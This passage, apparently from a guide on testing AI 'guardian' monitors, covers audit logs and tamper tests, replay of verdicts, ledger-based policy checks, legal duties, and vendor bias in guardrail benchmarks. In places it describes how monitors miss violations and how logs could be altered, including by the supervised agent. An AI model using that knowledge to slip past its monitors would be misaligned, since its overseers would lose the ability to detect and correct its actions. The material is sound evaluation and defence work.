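| Real violations stopped | 24 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| False alarms released | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Median time per alert | 3 minutes | 2 minutes |

Reviewers were faster with explanations and made as many correct decisions as without them, 48 of 60. But they became more likely to agree with the guardian when it was wrong. At Guardian D's strict threshold, the shop gets 140 real alerts and 200 false alarms a day. With that mix, explanations would lower the share of correct decisions from 80% to 77%.

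A difference of five false alarms out of 30 could easily be chance. To detect a drop of that size reliably, the test needs at least 110 false alarms in each condition, and more if only a few reviewers take part. A useful third group would see the suspicious step highlighted but no written reason. If this group does as well as the group that gets written reasons, the shop doesn't need them.

### What the audit record must hold

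Each decision needs a stored entry that somebody can understand without access to the live system. For the wrong-account refund, it might contain the following:

| Field | Example | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, run and step | Refund agent 7, run 88213, step 4 | To establish who acted |
| Input seen | Steps 1 to 3, the refund call, the tool definitions | To judge whether the guardian could have known |
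| Policy and model versions | Refund policy 12, guard model 3.1, prompt 5 | To apply the same rules and software |
| Score and threshold | 0.91, against 0.85 | To tell a clear case from a borderline one |
| Verdict and reason | Flag: account differs from payment record | To check the judgement |
| Action taken | Call blocked at 14:02:07 | To check whether the verdict took effect in time |
| Human override | Supervisor released the refund at 14:09: "customer changed bank" | To establish who took the final decision |

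The shop needs entries for actions the guardian passed as well as those it flagged, because otherwise nobody can investigate a missed violation.

"Input seen" is the easiest field to get wrong. A company might store the messages and calls but leave out the tool definitions, since they rarely change. In Jiao and Anderson's pairs, those definitions are the only difference between the safe run and the unsafe one, so an investigator without them couldn't tell the two runs apart.

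The identity field has to record who took each action. Nagarajan and colleagues studied telecom support runs in which customers could also use tools. Summaries of these runs often omitted whether the agent or the customer took an action, which caused most of the false alarms for one policy about roaming.

### Reconstructing, altering and replaying

A list of fields shows only what the vendor intended to store, so the first test is to reconstruct incidents from the audit record. The tester picks 20 incidents from the payment system and other receiving systems, because the guardian's log may have missed some events. Someone who knows nothing about the incidents gets only the audit record and answers eight fixed questions about each one, such as which agent acted, what the guardian had seen and whether any money moved. The tester then checks the answers against the records in the original systems.

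If the investigator gets 132 of the 160 answers right, can't answer 17 and gets 11 wrong, then 83% of what happened can be correctly reconstructed from the record. The wrong answers deserve the most attention because an investigator who finds a gap can look elsewhere, but usually won't do so after finding a false entry. A common false entry would be "blocked" for a refund that went through.

Next, the tester tries to alter the audit record undetected. This test is especially important for records of the guardian's own activity. Gartner's analysts want "immutable, timestamped logs" of that activity because, according to IT Brew, they fear that supervisory agents could otherwise introduce errors, vulnerabilities or compliance problems.

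A common safeguard is to give each entry a hash, a short code calculated from its contents and from the hash of the entry before it. Changing an old entry then breaks every later link. An administrator who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate all the codes, though, so the system should regularly copy the latest one to a place that this administrator can't change. The tester should attempt at least these alterations on a test copy:

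- change the verdict in an old entry;
- delete an entry from the middle of the log, and then the most recent ones;
- insert an entry with a false time;
- rewrite everything after a chosen point and recalculate the hashes.

The tester repeats each attempt with the access rights of the supervised agent, the guardian, a company administrator and the vendor's support staff, then tabulates which changes succeeded, which raised an alarm, and how long each alarm took. Deleting the latest entries is a particularly useful test because the remaining chain is still valid, so only the outside copy can reveal the loss.

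In the third exercise, a replay, the tester feeds stored inputs back to the guardian with the original policy, model version and threshold, and counts changed verdicts. For example, the tester might replay 500 flags and 500 passes from the shop and find that 12 flags become passes (2.4%) and 3 passes become flags (0.6%). The shop's guardian passes far more actions than it flags, so at these rates about 8 flags and 1,200 passes would change per day.

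Random variation in the guard model would produce roughly equal numbers of changes in each direction. An imbalance this large, if it also appears in a larger sample, means that the replay differs from the original conditions. The vendor may have updated the model without changing its version number, or the record may lack some of the input. A replay is impossible once the vendor retires the old model, so the buyer's contract should state how long the vendor will keep old versions available.

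Replaying the same cases with the current version tests whether an update has changed the guardian's behaviour, so the tester should report those results separately.

### Checking old runs against new rules

Companies sometimes need to check stored runs against a rule that didn't exist when the agent acted. After an incident, the shop might want to know whether any agent has ever emailed an address the customer hadn't mentioned. Normally a guard model would have to reread every run for each new rule.

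In October 2026, Nagarajan and colleagues tested a method that avoids rereading a run for each new policy. They used 900 runs, 300 from each of three agent benchmarks. A 12-billion-parameter model reads each run once, without being given any policies, and writes a ledger of what happened. Later, the same model checks each new policy using only the ledger. The best kind of ledger was a plain chronological account of about 1,100 tokens. Scripts worked out the right answers from the tool results, so the main scores don't depend on an LLM judge.

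The researchers grouped the policies into eight sets. The ledger method was significantly more accurate than rereading with the same model on four sets, with no significant difference on the other four. It did well on policies from an office-task benchmark that combine several facts, including the one about unmentioned email addresses. With false positives limited to 10%, it caught 60% of violations of those policies. The same model caught 6% when it reread the runs, and a 31-billion-parameter model caught 45%.

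The number of tokens a ledger saves depends on the number of checks. On the office tasks, eight separate checks of one run took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens with a ledger, including the tokens used to write it, and 240,000 by rereading. Rereading used slightly fewer tokens for a single check, but the ledger used fewer in total from the second check on. If the shop already knows all its new rules, it can put them in a single prompt, and rereading then uses about as many tokens as the ledger and is about as accurate.

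The ledger reader also responded to the wording of a policy. When an edit reversed the right verdict, the ledger reader judged both versions correctly in 88% of pairs, compared with 60% for the same model rereading the runs. But it sometimes reacted to edits that should have made no difference, and scored 74% on these, compared with 86% for rereading.

These ledgers are too incomplete to serve as the audit record. In a check of 611 actions that had a recipient, amount or file, the best ledgers included that detail with the action only 71% of the time. One ledger of a more structured type combined ten purchases into a single line and omitted the amounts.

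Ledgers did worst when the evidence was in long text. For agents that operate a computer, the AUROC was 0.77 with a ledger and 0.90 with the full run, because the evidence was mostly in file contents and command outputs. Ledgers also did worse than rereading the run on two policies about what a message said or whether the user had requested an action. Nobody has yet tested ledgers against an agent that tries to keep evidence out of them.

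Nagarajan and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the raw runs and having a person review them before any decision with serious consequences. The shop could use ledgers to find runs worth reading, but it shouldn't treat a clean ledger as proof that an agent complied. For simple rules, it may not need a ledger. If the log stores each refund's amount and destination, a script can find every refund over €100.

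### Legal duties and privacy

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate (Article 12). High-risk systems include many that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers and the organisations that use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise (Articles 19 and 26).

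The 2026 amendment delayed these duties. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment systems, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

The shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so these articles may never apply to it. For most high-risk systems, Article 12 describes what the logs are for but doesn't list the fields they must contain, so a company could meet the requirement with logs that have too little detail to replay even one decision.

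A more complete audit record creates a privacy problem because it copies customers' messages, addresses and payment details into another database. Even summaries carry this risk. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that ledgers contain personal data and need the same access controls as the runs they describe.

The shop can keep less personal data in the audit record without losing the evidence. It could replace each account number with a code generated with a secret key, using the same code each time an account appears. An investigator could then see that the refund went to a different account from the one in the payment record, without seeing either number. The tester then replays a sample of decisions with the original input and again with the codes. If 1% of verdicts change with the original input and 6% with the codes, the shop has lost some of its ability to reproduce decisions.

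Another option is to keep full inputs only for flagged actions and a random 1% of the rest, with a short entry for everything else. At the strict threshold, the shop would store about 2,300 full inputs a day instead of 200,000. But the guardian misses about 60 violations a day at that threshold, and on average the shop would have the full input for fewer than one of them. The shop should probably keep full inputs for all 2,000 daily actions that send money.

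Unalterable logs can also conflict with the duty to delete personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company may not keep personal data for longer than it needs them for the purpose at hand. The shop can store the personal details in a separate encrypted file, put only the file's hash in the permanent log, and destroy the encryption key when the retention period ends. The log still shows that nobody has changed the entry, but no one can replay the decision anymore. The retention period should therefore cover the time when the shop expects complaints, audits or lawsuits.

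## Keeping the vendor's interest out of the result

Every measure so far depends on choices about cases, settings and thresholds, and those choices can put a vendor's product first even if no verdict is falsified. The people who make them often sell one of the products. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), for example, comes mostly from Vectara employees and includes Vectara's own platform among the frameworks it compares.

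### Where a vendor can tilt a test

A vendor that runs a test, pays for one or controls access to its product has at least seven ways to influence the result:

- It can choose violations that suit its product. If its guardian reads payment records well, the test can consist mainly of wrong-account refunds and leave out split refunds.
- It can use cases that resemble its training data, perhaps without realising it, because the same software generated both.
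- It can tune its own product and leave its rivals on default settings. A guardian that never received the shop's refund policy will miss late refunds however good its guard model is.
- It can choose the threshold after seeing the results. Of the two hypothetical guardians compared earlier, D catches more violations at a false positive rate of 0.1% and C catches more at 10%, so both vendors could truthfully publish a win.
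- It can publish only the tests it wins. If two products are equally good and each test is a coin toss between them, a vendor that runs five tests has a 97% chance of winning at least one (1 − 0.5⁵).
- It can pay the tester, who then has a reason to avoid an embarrassing result.
- It can use licence terms to forbid customers from publishing benchmarks. Software companies have done this since the 1980s, when Oracle reacted to an unflattering database benchmark by the computer scientist David DeWitt. Lawyers still call such terms DeWitt clauses.

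Readers can check the cases, settings and thresholds in a detailed paper, but they usually can't find out about tests that were never published or benchmarks that a licence prevented.

### A comparison run by the winner

In April 2026, employees of Beijing Caizhi Tech published a test of their company's DKnownAI Guard against three competitors. *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks DKnownAI Guard first on both measures.

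The team drew 1,018 texts at random from eight public datasets of text labelled malicious or harmful. Reviewers relabelled every text, judging 852 harmful and 166 harmless. The team sent all the texts to the four products and converted each response to "blocked" or "allowed".

| | DKnownAI | Lakera | AWS | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts blocked (of 852) | 822 (96.5%) | 812 (95.3%) | 743 (87.2%) | 715 (83.9%) |
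| Harmless texts allowed (of 166) | 150 (90.4%) | 145 (87.3%) | 149 (89.8%) | 142 (85.5%) |
| All texts blocked (of 1,018) | 838 (82.3%) | 833 (81.8%) | 760 (74.7%) | 739 (72.6%) |

Random sampling kept the team from picking individual texts, but the team still chose the datasets. The datasets contain jailbreaks, toxic questions and attempts to override instructions, and none consists of recorded agent runs with tool calls. The test covers two kinds of risk, threats to the agent and harmful content, and DKnownAI Guard has a separate detection channel for each. One dataset, CSSBench, covers attack patterns specific to Chinese, which might favour a company in Beijing. Outsiders can't check whether it did, because the team reports neither the number of texts from each dataset nor the scores on each. Any of the four vendors could also have trained on these public datasets, and the team doesn't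 say whether it trained its own product on them.

The relabelling is a bigger concern, because the winning vendor's team decided what counted as an error. The paper doesn't report how many reviewers there were, how often they agreed, or whether they could see the products' verdicts. The last row of the table allows a partial check. Under the original labels every text is harmful, so the share blocked is the detection rate. DKnownAI Guard still comes first by that measure, but its lead over Lakera shrinks from ten texts to five. The result on harmless texts depends entirely on the relabelling, and DKnownAI Guard beat AWS there by a single text.

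The team gives no product versions, test dates or filter strengths, and doesn't say whether it contacted the other vendors. It does publish its rules for converting the responses, so readers can see that the thresholds differ between products. Azure's responses counted as "blocked" at any severity above zero, the most sensitive threshold possible, while Lakera's counted only at high confidence. Some of Lakera's 40 misses may therefore be texts that it flagged less confidently. A lower cut-off might have put Lakera ahead on detection, though with more false alarms. The team doesn't say when it chose these rules.

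The vendor of the winning product employs the team that wrote the paper, so the funding is not independent. The team explains that the public benchmark and proprietary dataset it used in an earlier evaluation covered attacks on agents too thinly. That is a decent reason for a new test, but the team registered no plan in advance, so a reader can't tell whether it ran other tests and left them unpublished. The paper doesn't discuss the competitors' licence terms.

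The interpretation also favours the vendor's own product. Li and colleagues attribute the lower scores on harmless texts to the difficulty of the data rather than a deficiency in the products, but in the conclusion they cite Azure's score as evidence of a common deficiency.

The paper is still worth reading because it gives raw counts, so anyone can redo the arithmetic. AWS missed 109 harmful texts and Azure missed 137, while DKnownAI Guard missed 30 and Lakera missed 40. That gap is too wide to be chance, though other filter settings might narrow it. The most credible result is that DKnownAI Guard blocked 16 of 166 harmless texts, because the vendor designed the test and this result makes its product look worse. The harmless texts were borderline cases, so the 9.6% rate isn't a forecast for ordinary traffic. A buyer could reasonably use the paper to shortlist DKnownAI Guard and Lakera, but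 not to choose between them.

A different set of cases can change a product's score greatly. The counts in the table give AWS an F1 of 0.92. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), an earlier version of the GuardSet-X study, Amazon's Bedrock guardrail averaged 0.28 on cases based on the EU AI Act and scored zero in one of the 27 categories. The two tests may also have used different versions and settings, so the cases may not explain the whole gap.

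### GuardBench, an outside test that vendors announce

Bassani and Sanchez (2024), who wrote *GuardBench*, work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and had no product to promote. They also published their rules for choosing data. From more than 100 datasets, they kept those that were public, had permissive licences and didn't rely on automated tools for their labels. They added some of their own, for a total of 40, and compared 13 models on them.

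IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* (2025), the best-known account of the ranking, reported that the company's own Granite Guardian models held six of the top ten places. The best four scored 85% or 86%, while models from Nvidia and Meta scored between 76% and 82%. A company that enters many versions of a model has more chances at first place and takes up places that rivals might otherwise have had.

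GuardBench is narrower than a buyer would think from reading only IBM's article, which describes it as a measure of how well models detect harmful content, hallucinations and jailbreak attempts. Its 40 datasets cover hate, violence, self-harm and similar content, and none is for detecting hallucinations. Bassani and Sanchez also excluded datasets built to test jailbreaks, except for the plain harmful requests in them.

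The GuardBench leaderboard ranks models by F1, but 19 of the 40 datasets contain only unsafe texts, so a model that flagged everything would get a perfect F1 on those 19. In May 2025, the leaderboard's sections on detailed results and reproducibility still read "Coming soon", although Bassani stated in *GuardBench*'s software documentation that the supplied scripts could reproduce all the results.

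GuardBench is two years old and its datasets are public, so developers could have trained on them, deliberately or not. It also consists of prompts and conversations, so it doesn't test tool calls. It is more independent than the DKnownAI comparison, but the shop can learn almost nothing from it about how a guardian would handle refunds.

### What antivirus testers learned

Antivirus testers faced these problems decades ago. *A Guideline to Anti-Malware-Software testing* (Marx, 2000) required testers to be independent of antivirus companies and accept no sponsorship. *Testing of Dynamic Detection* (2007), a paper from the testing lab AV-TEST, added that a lab must be able to reproduce and prove any result a vendor disputes.

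AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing institute, tests products on clean material as well as attacks. In November 2026, it tested each of several security products with 250 phishing links and 250 clean links, according to TechRadar's *NordVPN scores a podium finish in anti-phishing tests among top antivirus providers* (2026). Certification requires a product to block at least 85% of the phishing links. NordVPN blocked 92% with no false alarms, and the top two products blocked 94%.

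AV-Comparatives takes the same approach in its *Business Security Test March-June 2026* (2026), which covers 16 vendors. AAP's *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* (2026) explains that the false alarm tests cover common business software and other programs.

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include testers and vendors, turned such habits into common rules. According to eWeek's *Anti-Malware Testing Guidelines Important First Step*, its early principles required testers to check that their samples were malicious and to work openly. After several disputes over published tests, AMTSO drafted a formal standard, which Global Security Mag's *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards* presented as a way to judge whether tests were open, transparent and fair. A later version, the *Testing Protocol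 Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019), sets out how testers and vendors should behave.

AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026), a public listing of one such test, lists two vendors as participants and six only as "included", so the lab could test a product without its vendor's participation. The listing also gives the exact version of all eight products.

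### An AI security test under AMTSO's rules

SecureIQLab's test plan, *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), applies these rules to AI products. It lists 18 candidate products, including ones from Cato Networks, Pillar Security and Google. SecureIQLab installs each product with the vendor's recommended default settings and discloses any deviation. Vendors confirm the configuration before testing. Eight of the 32 scenarios test for false alarms, using harmless content such as a training document that quotes an attack or an order number that looks like a password.

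Vendors have two weeks to dispute their results. SecureIQLab retests only if it accepts there was a configuration error, and applies any scoring change to every product. A vendor can ask to withdraw if its product is out of scope or not yet generally available, or if publication wouldn't serve the public interest. The report then lists it as "Participant, not tested" or "Tested, not published", so readers can see that it withdrew.

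Two of these arrangements could still give vendors some influence. The withdrawal period lasts until the end of the dispute phase, when vendors have already seen their preliminary results, and "public interest" is vague enough that a vendor with poor results might try to use it. SecureIQLab describes the test as independently funded, but vendors can buy the right to use their results in marketing. That gives the lab a reason to want good results, even if no vendor pays to take part. Its claim of independent funding would be more convincing if it published how much it earns from each tested vendor.

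The plan excludes standalone firewalls for agents and for MCP traffic. One scenario covers unsafe actions by an AI system's plugins, but SecureIQLab says it isn't meant to evaluate dedicated runtime firewalls. So the test provides little evidence about guardian agents, but its procedure would suit them.

### MITRE, NSS Labs and vendors who object

MITRE, the non-profit behind the ATLAS catalogue, also evaluates security products. It imitates a known hacker group's attack and publishes what each product detected at each step, with no overall score or ranking. Readers can apply their own weights, as the shop did with its two kinds of refund, but vendors still choose whichever measure puts them first and advertise a win. Participation is also voluntary. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks stayed out of the 2025 round, saying they wanted to concentrate on their products and customers,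 so buyers could no longer compare several of the biggest suppliers in the same test.

A dispute over NSS Labs, a US testing company, shows what can happen when a vendor doesn't accept the setup. In 2017, the security vendor CrowdStrike asked a court to stop NSS Labs from publishing a test of its software, arguing partly that the test broke its licence terms. The court refused, and NSS Labs published. Buyers had been reading the results for two years when the companies settled and NSS Labs withdrew them, acknowledging that its test was incomplete and that it hadn't properly enabled the product's prevention features. CrowdStrike's complaint about configuration therefore had some merit.

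NSS Labs had meanwhile sued CrowdStrike, two other vendors and AMTSO, alleging that they had conspired to restrict independent testing. It later dropped the case, so no court decided whether this was true. The worry is still reasonable, because vendors gain some control over who can test them if they help write the testing standard and then refuse to cooperate with anyone who doesn't follow it.

NSS Labs closed in 2020 but has since returned. Its *Zscaler Zero Trust Exchange Delivers Strong Threat Protection* gives the product's full version number and states that NSS Labs used the recommended or default configuration. NSS Labs has also developed a method for testing AI protection systems. According to IT Brief UK, NSS Labs wants tests of AI controls, including safeguards for agents, to be independent, adversarial and based on real-world use.

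Most of these procedures carry over to guardians: clean cases alongside the attacks, published version numbers, a chance for vendors to check the configuration, and fixed rules for disputes and withdrawals. The test cases are harder to carry over because they depend on each customer's policy. A €250 refund may break one shop's policy and be routine at another, whereas malware is malicious on every customer's computer. New cases are also harder to collect, since records of agents breaking policy mostly stay in companies' private logs, while antivirus labs can collect new attacks every day.

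Testing with default settings is also less informative for a guardian than for antivirus software. Newly installed antivirus software can recognise malware, but a guardian can't enforce the shop's refund limit until it receives the policy. A test on defaults alone would mainly measure how closely each vendor's built-in rules happen to resemble the shop's.

### FIOR and the difference between checking claims and measuring detection

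Some outside assessments check a vendor's claims without measuring error rates. For example, NCC Group's November 2026 assessment of FIOR's AI gateway, which used the NCSC's method, examined 72 claims and found none unmet and one in doubt. Biometric Update reports that the doubt concerned accessibility, because FIOR hadn't shown that people with disabilities could securely install, use and maintain the product.

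The assessors review evidence that the vendor supplies and grade each claim as met, unmet, in doubt or dependent on an assumption. They look at matters such as secure development, updates, logging and data protection. The findings apply only to version 26.2 of the gateway, and completing the assessment isn't a certification.

This process is more independent than a vendor's own test because a government agency wrote the method and approves the companies that use it. It isn't fully independent, since the vendor supplies the evidence and may also choose the assessor. NCC Group's *Strengthening cross domain product assurance* describes a similar assessment, for which the software company Acubed IT hired NCC Group because it wanted a clearer way to demonstrate its product's security to customers.

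A full assessment report can reveal what an announcement leaves out. FIOR says no information leaves the customer's organisation, but the report describes outgoing connections to a control system that FIOR hosts, without specifying what data they carry. There may be a harmless explanation, such as software updates, but the shop should ask for it before sending customer data through the gateway.

To verify a claim, an assessor needs enough evidence that a function exists and works as described, but measuring how well it detects violations takes hundreds of labelled cases. Suppose a vendor claims that its gateway blocks any action outside an agent's permissions, and an assessor confirms this. The shop's agent has permission to issue refunds under €100, so the gateway lets it send €60 to the wrong account. The claim is true, but the gateway misses the violation because nobody wrote a rule comparing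 the refund's destination with the payment record.

The shop needs both kinds of evidence, and its evaluation should never combine them into one score.

### Funding and access

Arguments about who should pay an evaluator became more urgent in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic committed to hosting embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company and examine its safety practices. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business Faculty leading the work.

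The main argument for the arrangement is that it gives evaluators access that an outsider with only a finished model lacks. Anthropic says the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe training, talk to staff and study how the company builds and deploys its models. Work on this scale is also expensive, and banning companies from ever paying for it could leave too few people to do it.

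The main argument against it is that Accenture has other business with Anthropic. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. That other business might matter more than the fee itself. If a hypothetical consultancy earns €200,000 from an evaluation and €5 million a year from other work for the same client, a critical report puts 25 times the fee at risk.

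A vendor can still influence an evaluator it doesn't pay. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic had an opportunity to review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. Such a review can catch factual mistakes and accidental disclosures, but it could also soften the wording, especially if the evaluator needs the company's permission to test its next model. METR disclosed the arrangement, so readers can at least take it into account.

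Disclosure can make a test with commercial ties useful. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, was produced in partnership with Nvidia, which developed several of the tested models. Artificial Analysis says it conducted the analysis independently. It followed the developers' documentation when running each model and published all the prompts, so readers can check the results by repeating the test on the same three public datasets. They cannot check whether the partnership affected the choice of datasets.

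The simplest solution is for the buyer to pay for the guardian's evaluation. If that is too expensive, several buyers can share the cost, or every vendor can pay the same non-refundable fee before testing starts. The tester should disclose all other income from the tested vendors. Vendors may send written comments on factual errors in the draft, but the tester alone should decide on the text. The report should also state what the tester asked to examine but couldn't.

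### A protocol for a fair test

The shop could use the following procedure to compare guardians:

1. Before contacting any vendor, write down the requirements, severity weights, pass marks, number of cases and sources of funding. Publish this plan with a date, together with a hash of the sealed cases. The hash lets anyone confirm later that nobody changed them.
2. Invite every vendor that meets the published conditions. Give each one the same policy, the same released cases and the same two weeks to configure its product. Have each vendor confirm its settings in writing, and record the version.
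3. Fix each product's threshold on the released cases, for example at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Nobody may change it afterwards.
4. Have people who don't work for any vendor run the sealed cases on all the products in the same week. Store every raw response, including errors and refusals to answer.
5. Send each vendor its own results and allow two weeks for disputes. Apply every correction to all the products, and print each vendor's reply next to its results.
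6. Publish the results on a date set in the plan, whoever wins. List the vendors that declined or withdrew, and the stage at which they did so.

The dispute step can itself introduce bias. Suppose the sealed set has 400 violations, and guardian E catches 340 (85%) while guardian F catches 352 (88%). E's vendor disputes 20 of E's misses, and the reviewers agree that 8 of those actions were permitted. E's detection rate rises to 340 of 392, or 86.7%. F had flagged 6 of those 8 actions, so its rate becomes 346 of 392, or 88.3%, and it has 6 more false alarms.

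These corrections are right, but vendors have no reason to report label errors that help them, so the vendor that files the most disputes tends to gain. To counter this, reviewers who don't know which product gave which verdict should recheck every case where the products disagree and a random sample of the rest.

Vendors may object that the tester misconfigured their product, and the CrowdStrike dispute shows that they can be right. The protocol therefore lets vendors check the settings before the test. If a vendor had that chance and still finds a mistake afterward, the tester can run the product again and publish both results, with an explanation. The original result is still useful because if a professional tester got the settings wrong with the vendor's help, many customers probably will too.

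Vendors may also object that the tested version is already out of date, since guard models change often and a test takes weeks to publish. The tester can give the version and date of every product, and offer to test new versions on fresh sealed cases under the same rules. The new result should appear beside the old one. If it replaced the old one, vendors could keep retesting until they got a good score.

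A vendor can't challenge a result without seeing the cases behind it, but publishing all the cases would let every vendor train on them and might help attackers. The tester can publish the scoring rules, the number of cases per rule and perhaps 10% of the cases, and keep the rest sealed. If a vendor disputes a result, an outside reviewer can inspect the relevant sealed cases under a confidentiality agreement, or the tester can show them to the vendor and then retire them. Vendors may also fear that the report will reveal how their detection works. The tester has to publish what the product did with each type of case, but can leave out how the product reached its verdict.

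## Comparing products on equal terms

The same product can get very different scores in different tests. GuardionAI and NeuralTrust both sell filters for attacks on language models, and each company's test ranks its own product first. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), who had no product to sell, compared 33 systems from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*. The table shows some of these results alongside those from the DKnownAI comparison in the previous section.

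| Product | Test | Attacks or harmful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | GuardionAI | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| Amazon Bedrock | NeuralTrust | 74.1% | 0.0% |
| Amazon Bedrock | DKnownAI | 87.2% | 10.2% |
| Azure | GuardionAI | 27.9% | 2.4% |
| Azure | NeuralTrust | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| Azure | DKnownAI | 83.9% | 14.5% |
| Lakera Guard | Waibl and colleagues, jailbreaks | 95.3% | 81.9% |
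| Lakera Guard | DKnownAI | 95.3% | 12.7% |

The two vendors' tests don't even agree on whether Amazon or Azure detects more attacks. At least five differences between tests can cause such gaps:

- **Policy:** Waibl and colleagues label a harmless request as harmless even if it comes wrapped in a jailbreak, such as an elaborate role-play. Lakera Guard flags most of these. A company that wants to reject every jailbreak attempt, whatever it asks for, would count many of those flags as correct.
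- **Unit:** NeuralTrust counts single prompts, while GuardionAI also includes conversations that turn hostile over several messages. Tests of guardians may count steps or whole runs.
- **Base rate:** Kumar (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Guardrail Providers*, reports 75% precision for Pangea on a test that is half attacks. That implies it flagged a third of the harmless prompts, many of them deliberately about security. With the same error rates and 1% attacks, its precision would be 3%.
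- **Threshold:** Bedrock's detection rate in NeuralTrust's test ranges from 44.8% to 74.1%, depending on the setting.
- **Version:** Cloud vendors can update a guard model without changing the product's name.

Mozilla.ai has made most of this a rule for its own software. According to *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, two scores can be ranked together only if they have the same dataset revision, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and testing software. A buyer should also check that the unit and the product version match.

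### Re-reading the GuardionAI leaderboard

The results in GuardionAI's *Agent Security Benchmark* are vendor data, although the benchmark calls them independent. Its leaderboard ranks filters for prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in text) by F1. The last two columns below show precision and F1 recalculated for traffic in which 1% of messages are attacks.

| Product | Detection | False positives | Published F1 | Precision at 1% | F1 at 1% |
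|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGuard (GuardionAI) | 84.6% | 16.3% | 86.3% | 5.0% | 9% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 27.9% | 2.4% | 43.0% | 10.5% | 15% |
| Google Model Armor | 10.7% | 4.7% | 18.7% | 2.2% | 4% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 5.7% | 0.3% | 10.8% | 16.1% | 8% |

Ranking by precision reverses the order of ModernGuard, Azure and Amazon, and ranking by the recalculated F1 puts Azure first.

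None of these rankings settles the choice, which depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. Among 10,000 messages with 100 attacks, ModernGuard would catch 85 attacks and raise about 1,614 false alarms. Azure would catch 28 with 238 false alarms, and Amazon 6 with 30. ModernGuard would therefore raise about 24 more false alarms than Azure for each extra attack it catches, and Azure would raise about 9 more than Amazon. If a missed attack does more than 24 times as much harm as a false alarm, ModernGuard is the best of the three. Azure is best if the ratio is between 9 and 24, and Amazon if it is between 5 and 9. Below 5, the buyer would be better off with no filter.

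These products also run at very different operating points. At Azure's false positive rate of 2.4%, ModernGuard's detection rate could be almost anything from 12% to 85%. A buyer would get the 12% by ignoring a random 85% of ModernGuard's alerts. Azure's detection rate of 27.9% falls inside that range, so the leaderboard doesn't show which product is better at the same false positive rate.

The F1 ranking also fails a simpler check, which is comparison with a dummy product. *raucle-bench leaderboard* includes two of these, one that always blocks and one that always allows, to help readers interpret the real scores. GuardionAI's figures imply that between 55% and 59% of its test items were attacks. On such a test, a filter that blocked everything would have an F1 of 71% to 74% and rank second, far ahead of Azure.

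The company has published other figures for what appears to be the same test. GuardionAI's *ModernGuard-1*, a description of a newer model, repeats the F1 scores but gives false positive rates of 11.2% for the older ModernGuard, 3.2% for Azure and 1.9% for Amazon. With those rates, precision at a 1% base rate would be 7%, 8% and 3%, so Amazon would drop from first place to third. The leaderboard's rates are more believable. We can calculate the share of attacks in the test from a product's precision, detection rate and false positive rate, and the result should be about the same for every product. The leaderboard's rates give 55% to 59%, while the other set gives 50% to 90%.

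GuardionAI also claims an F1 of 96.3% for the newer model, with 1.8% false positives. If those figures are right, the new version would have a precision of about 35% at a 1% base rate and would rank first by either measure. GuardionAI's *The AI Firewall SDK* gives 97.2% for "Modern-Guard-v1" on another test. A buyer would have to ask which of these models GuardionAI currently sells.

### A rival with 98.4% false positives

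A product may score very badly because the tester used it for something it wasn't built to do. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) presents a rule-based guardian for agents' tool calls and compares it with several rivals on 630 actions. One rival, Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, adds safety checks to chatbots and other language-model applications. It needs a language model to make its judgements, and Yang used DeepSeek-V3, which Yang also tested on its own.

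| | Safe actions flagged (of 188) | Dangerous actions let through (of 344) | Correct verdicts (of 630) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo Guardrails with DeepSeek-V3 | 98.4% | 0.0% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 3.2% | 1.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 2.1% | 6.4% | 95.4% |
| 50 simple text patterns | 0.0% | 85.2% | 37.9% |

DeepSeek-V3 could tell most safe actions from dangerous ones, so the 98.4% must come from how the test connected it to NeMo Guardrails. Yang took a check meant for users' chat messages and gave it a custom prompt about agent actions. Yang attributes the result to a design intended for chatbots, not to tuning, but also mentions that NeMo Guardrails supports checks on tool calls and reports no test of those. The result is therefore good evidence against this setup but weak evidence about the product.

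Four checks help to tell a weak product from a misused one:

- Run the product on the kind of input its documentation describes. If it gets close to its published score there and fails only on tool calls, the input is probably the problem.
- Run the underlying model without the product, as Yang did.
- Compare the detection rate with the false positive rate. If they are nearly equal, as with 100% and 98.4%, the product is giving almost the same answer to everything. A weak product usually does better on easy cases than on hard ones.
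- Read some of the raw responses. The software may treat any reply it can't interpret as "block".

If a product scores badly on tool calls and its vendor doesn't claim to support them, the report should list the product as "not designed for this input" and leave it out of the ranking. If the vendor sells the product for supervising agents and has confirmed the settings, the report should keep the score.

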